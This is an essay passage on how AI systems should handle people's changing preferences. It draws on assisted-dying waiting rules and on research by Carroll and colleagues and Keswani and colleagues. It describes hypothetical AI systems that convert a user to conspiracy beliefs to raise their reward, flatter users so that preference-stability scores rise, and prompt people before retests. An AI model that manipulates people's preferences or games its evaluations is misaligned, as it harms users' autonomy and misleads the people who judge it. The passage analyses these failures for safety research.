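Waiting mostly harms people whose preference is already settled. They suffer for longer, and some die or lose the capacity to decide before the wait is over. A rule that requires consent at the last moment can also lead people to die sooner. Audrey Parker, a Canadian, chose an assisted death earlier than she wanted because she feared losing the capacity to confirm her consent. Since 2021, Canada has let people in her position waive the final confirmation in writing.

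If 8 in 100 patients would withdraw within 15 days, a 15-day wait protects those 8 and delays the other 92. The delay may be justified if it prevents an irreversible mistake, especially for someone who could live for years. It is much harder to justify for someone with two weeks left, who would spend all that time waiting. Canada's separate rules for people who are and aren't near death roughly follow this reasoning.

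Patients in Oregon can also wait less formally, because they take the drug themselves and can keep the choice open by putting it off. Of the 637 people who received a prescription in 2025, 358 died from taking the drug and at least 100 died of other causes without taking it. Some of those 100 may have changed their minds. Others may have become too ill, or may have mainly wanted to know that they had the option.

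### When earlier and later answers disagree

An AI system that learns what people want will eventually get conflicting answers from the same person. Suppose a woman helps train a system that recommends who should receive a kidney. In her first session, she considers how long patients have waited and how many years of life they would gain, and she chooses Patient B, who has waited longer. In her last session, she considers only years of life and chooses Patient A.

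Keswani and colleagues saw people simplify their decisions like this and could not tell from the choices alone whether the participants were tired or had learned what mattered to them. They suggest that a system could follow the latest preference, the earlier one or a combination, and argue that the right rule depends on why the preference changed. The table shows what each rule would do in two versions of the woman's case. In one, she did the last session after a night shift. In the other, she had realised that a long wait may only mean that a patient's doctor put them on the list early, and had decided that waiting time shouldn't count.

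| Rule | She was tired | She had learned something |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the latest answer | Copies a shortcut she took because she was tired | Gets her considered view |
| Follow the earlier answer | Gets her considered view | Ignores what she learned |
| Combine the two | Gives waiting time too little weight | Gives waiting time too much weight |
| Ask why she changed | Works if she realises that she was tired | Works if she can explain what she learned |

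Combining the answers gives the wrong result in both cases, though it is never as far off as the worst alternative. If waiting time had 40% of the weight in her first session and none in her last, the average would give it 20%, a policy she never held. Averaging makes more sense when answers vary at random around a stable preference, because the errors then tend to cancel out.

Some existing methods give recent choices more weight, and others treat conflicting choices as noise. A method that favours recent choices would suit the woman who had learned something but not the one who was tired. Unstable answers make people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues found that one kind of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent reasoning were both unstable than for people who were stable in both. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since no model can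 predict random answers.

Asking why is the best of the four rules, but people can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice, as they did in the choice blindness experiments. Showing the woman both of her answers on a day when she is rested would help. If she chose Patient A because she was tired, she will probably go back to Patient B. If she has changed her mind about waiting time, she will probably choose Patient A again and be able to say why.

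Sometimes a person's earlier preference is about their later ones. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. If the assistant orders it, her earlier instruction was useless, since she gave it for exactly this situation. But if the assistant refuses forever, it holds her to a rule she may have outgrown. She could have agreed at the start that cancelling the rule takes a day's notice. That would keep her from acting on most cravings but still let her cancel the rule if she had really changed her mind.

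Canada's written waiver deals with a harder version of Alice's problem. A patient who has lost the capacity to decide can still receive an assisted death on the date she chose earlier. But if she resists with words, sounds or gestures, even in confusion, the waiver no longer applies. An AI system could similarly require less evidence to stop an irreversible action than to begin one.

### Rewarding the answers you can influence

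An assistant that talks to people can cause the changes in preference that it has to interpret. This matters a great deal if its developers train it on what people say afterwards. Carroll and colleagues study the problem by adapting a standard model in which an AI system chooses actions to earn the highest total score, called its reward. The scoring rule is normally fixed, but in their version it reflects the person's current state of mind, which the AI's actions can change.

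Their example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first he hates them, so the first one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. If the system shows him *n* of them in a row, its total is:

total = −100 + 100 × (*n* − 1) = 100 × (*n* − 2)

Leaving Bob alone scores 0. One conspiracy theory scores −100, two score 0 and ten score 800. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, and he will be satisfied with the result. By his original standards, the ten would have scored −1,000.

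Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this. But if Bob already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep showing him conspiracy content and would try to revive his interest if he ever lost it. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time might not end it, because if he still believed, he would say he wanted more.

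They compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences should count, including those the person has at the start, at each moment, or at the end, and those they would have had without the AI. Every rule can either reward influence that people wouldn't want or make the system too cautious to be much use. One of the most cautious rules allows an action only if every version of the person would be at least as well off with the system as without it, so in Bob's case the system can only leave him alone.

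These toy examples show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. A year later, Keswani and colleagues cited the work as a reason to collect data on how real people's preferences change. But their AI models only predicted people's choices and couldn't influence them, so their experiment doesn't test the incentive.

Stability can look like a safe target because a stable preference seems to be one the system has left alone. Carroll and colleagues note that some researchers have proposed aiming for preferences that stay the same. But suppose a company scores its shopping assistants by how many parents give the same answer a month later. In this invented example, 70 out of 100 parents at first name the stroller that suits them and 30 name the wrong one.

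| | Assistant that explains both sides | Assistant that agrees with the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Started right and stayed | 66 | 68 |
| Started right and switched | 4 | 2 |
| Started wrong and stayed | 12 | 28 |
| Started wrong and switched | 18 | 2 |
| **Same answer after a month** | **78** | **96** |
| **Suitable stroller after a month** | **84** | **70** |

The agreeable assistant scores 18 points higher on stability, although it leaves 14 more parents with the wrong stroller. Its score is higher mainly because it prevents people from correcting their mistakes. If training favours whatever raises the score, and agreeing with people raises it, the assistant will learn to agree, even if nobody designs it to make people rigid.

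An assistant could also raise the score without changing what anyone thinks, by reminding people of their last answer just before the retest or steering them towards easy questions. A high score would then be even weaker evidence that their preferences were considered.

Scoring the assistant only on people's immediate reactions would remove its incentive to prepare them for a retest, but would leave other bad incentives in place. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which wins a click now but loses the user's trust later. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait every time. A system that plans further ahead can account for the lost trust, but it also has time to influence users in slower ways, so no planning horizon is safe in general.

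### Partial remedies

Developers can judge how an assistant helped someone decide as well as whether the decision lasted. Reviewers could check whether it asked about the father's flat before suggesting a stroller, and whether it gave him the best case for the other stroller. They could also count how often it challenged him, as researchers did in the career trial. An assistant could also learn to satisfy the reviewers, for example by mentioning kerbs in a way that makes the risk sound silly. The father's response when someone else gives him a strong reason to reconsider is harder to fake. A better score would reward keeping an answer when nothing relevant has changed and changing it when something has.

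Making choices reversible reduces the harm of getting a preference wrong, whoever or whatever shaped it. An assistant could order the stroller from a shop that accepts returns, then ask the father a few days before the return deadline whether he wants to keep it. If someone asks it at midnight to send an angry resignation letter, it could save the letter as a draft and offer to send it in the morning. It should let people override the delay, since some will have been planning to resign for months. When a choice is easy to undo, the delay may do more harm than the mistake it prevents, so the assistant should usually just do what the person asks.

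An AI assistant also shouldn't run the retest used to judge it. Assisted-dying laws apply a similar principle. In Oregon, a second doctor must confirm that the patient is capable of deciding, and at least one of the two witnesses must not be a relative. From April 2027, Victoria will bar health practitioners from providing assisted dying to relatives or to anyone whose death would benefit them. For an AI assistant, a separate organisation could contact people on a date the assistant doesn't know and ask them to choose again without showing them their earlier answer.

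If an independent organisation runs the retest, the assistant can't prompt people at the last minute, but it could already have made them less willing to change their minds. Training the assistant on the results would still reward it for doing so, whoever runs the retest. Keeping the results out of training helps, though a company that releases whichever version scores best will still favour assistants that make people rigid. The organisation could make this less likely by giving half of the people a good new reason to change their answer before the retest, then publishing how many in each half did. If an assistant had made people rigid, few in either half would change their answer, which would be a good result for the half given no new reason but a bad one for the other.
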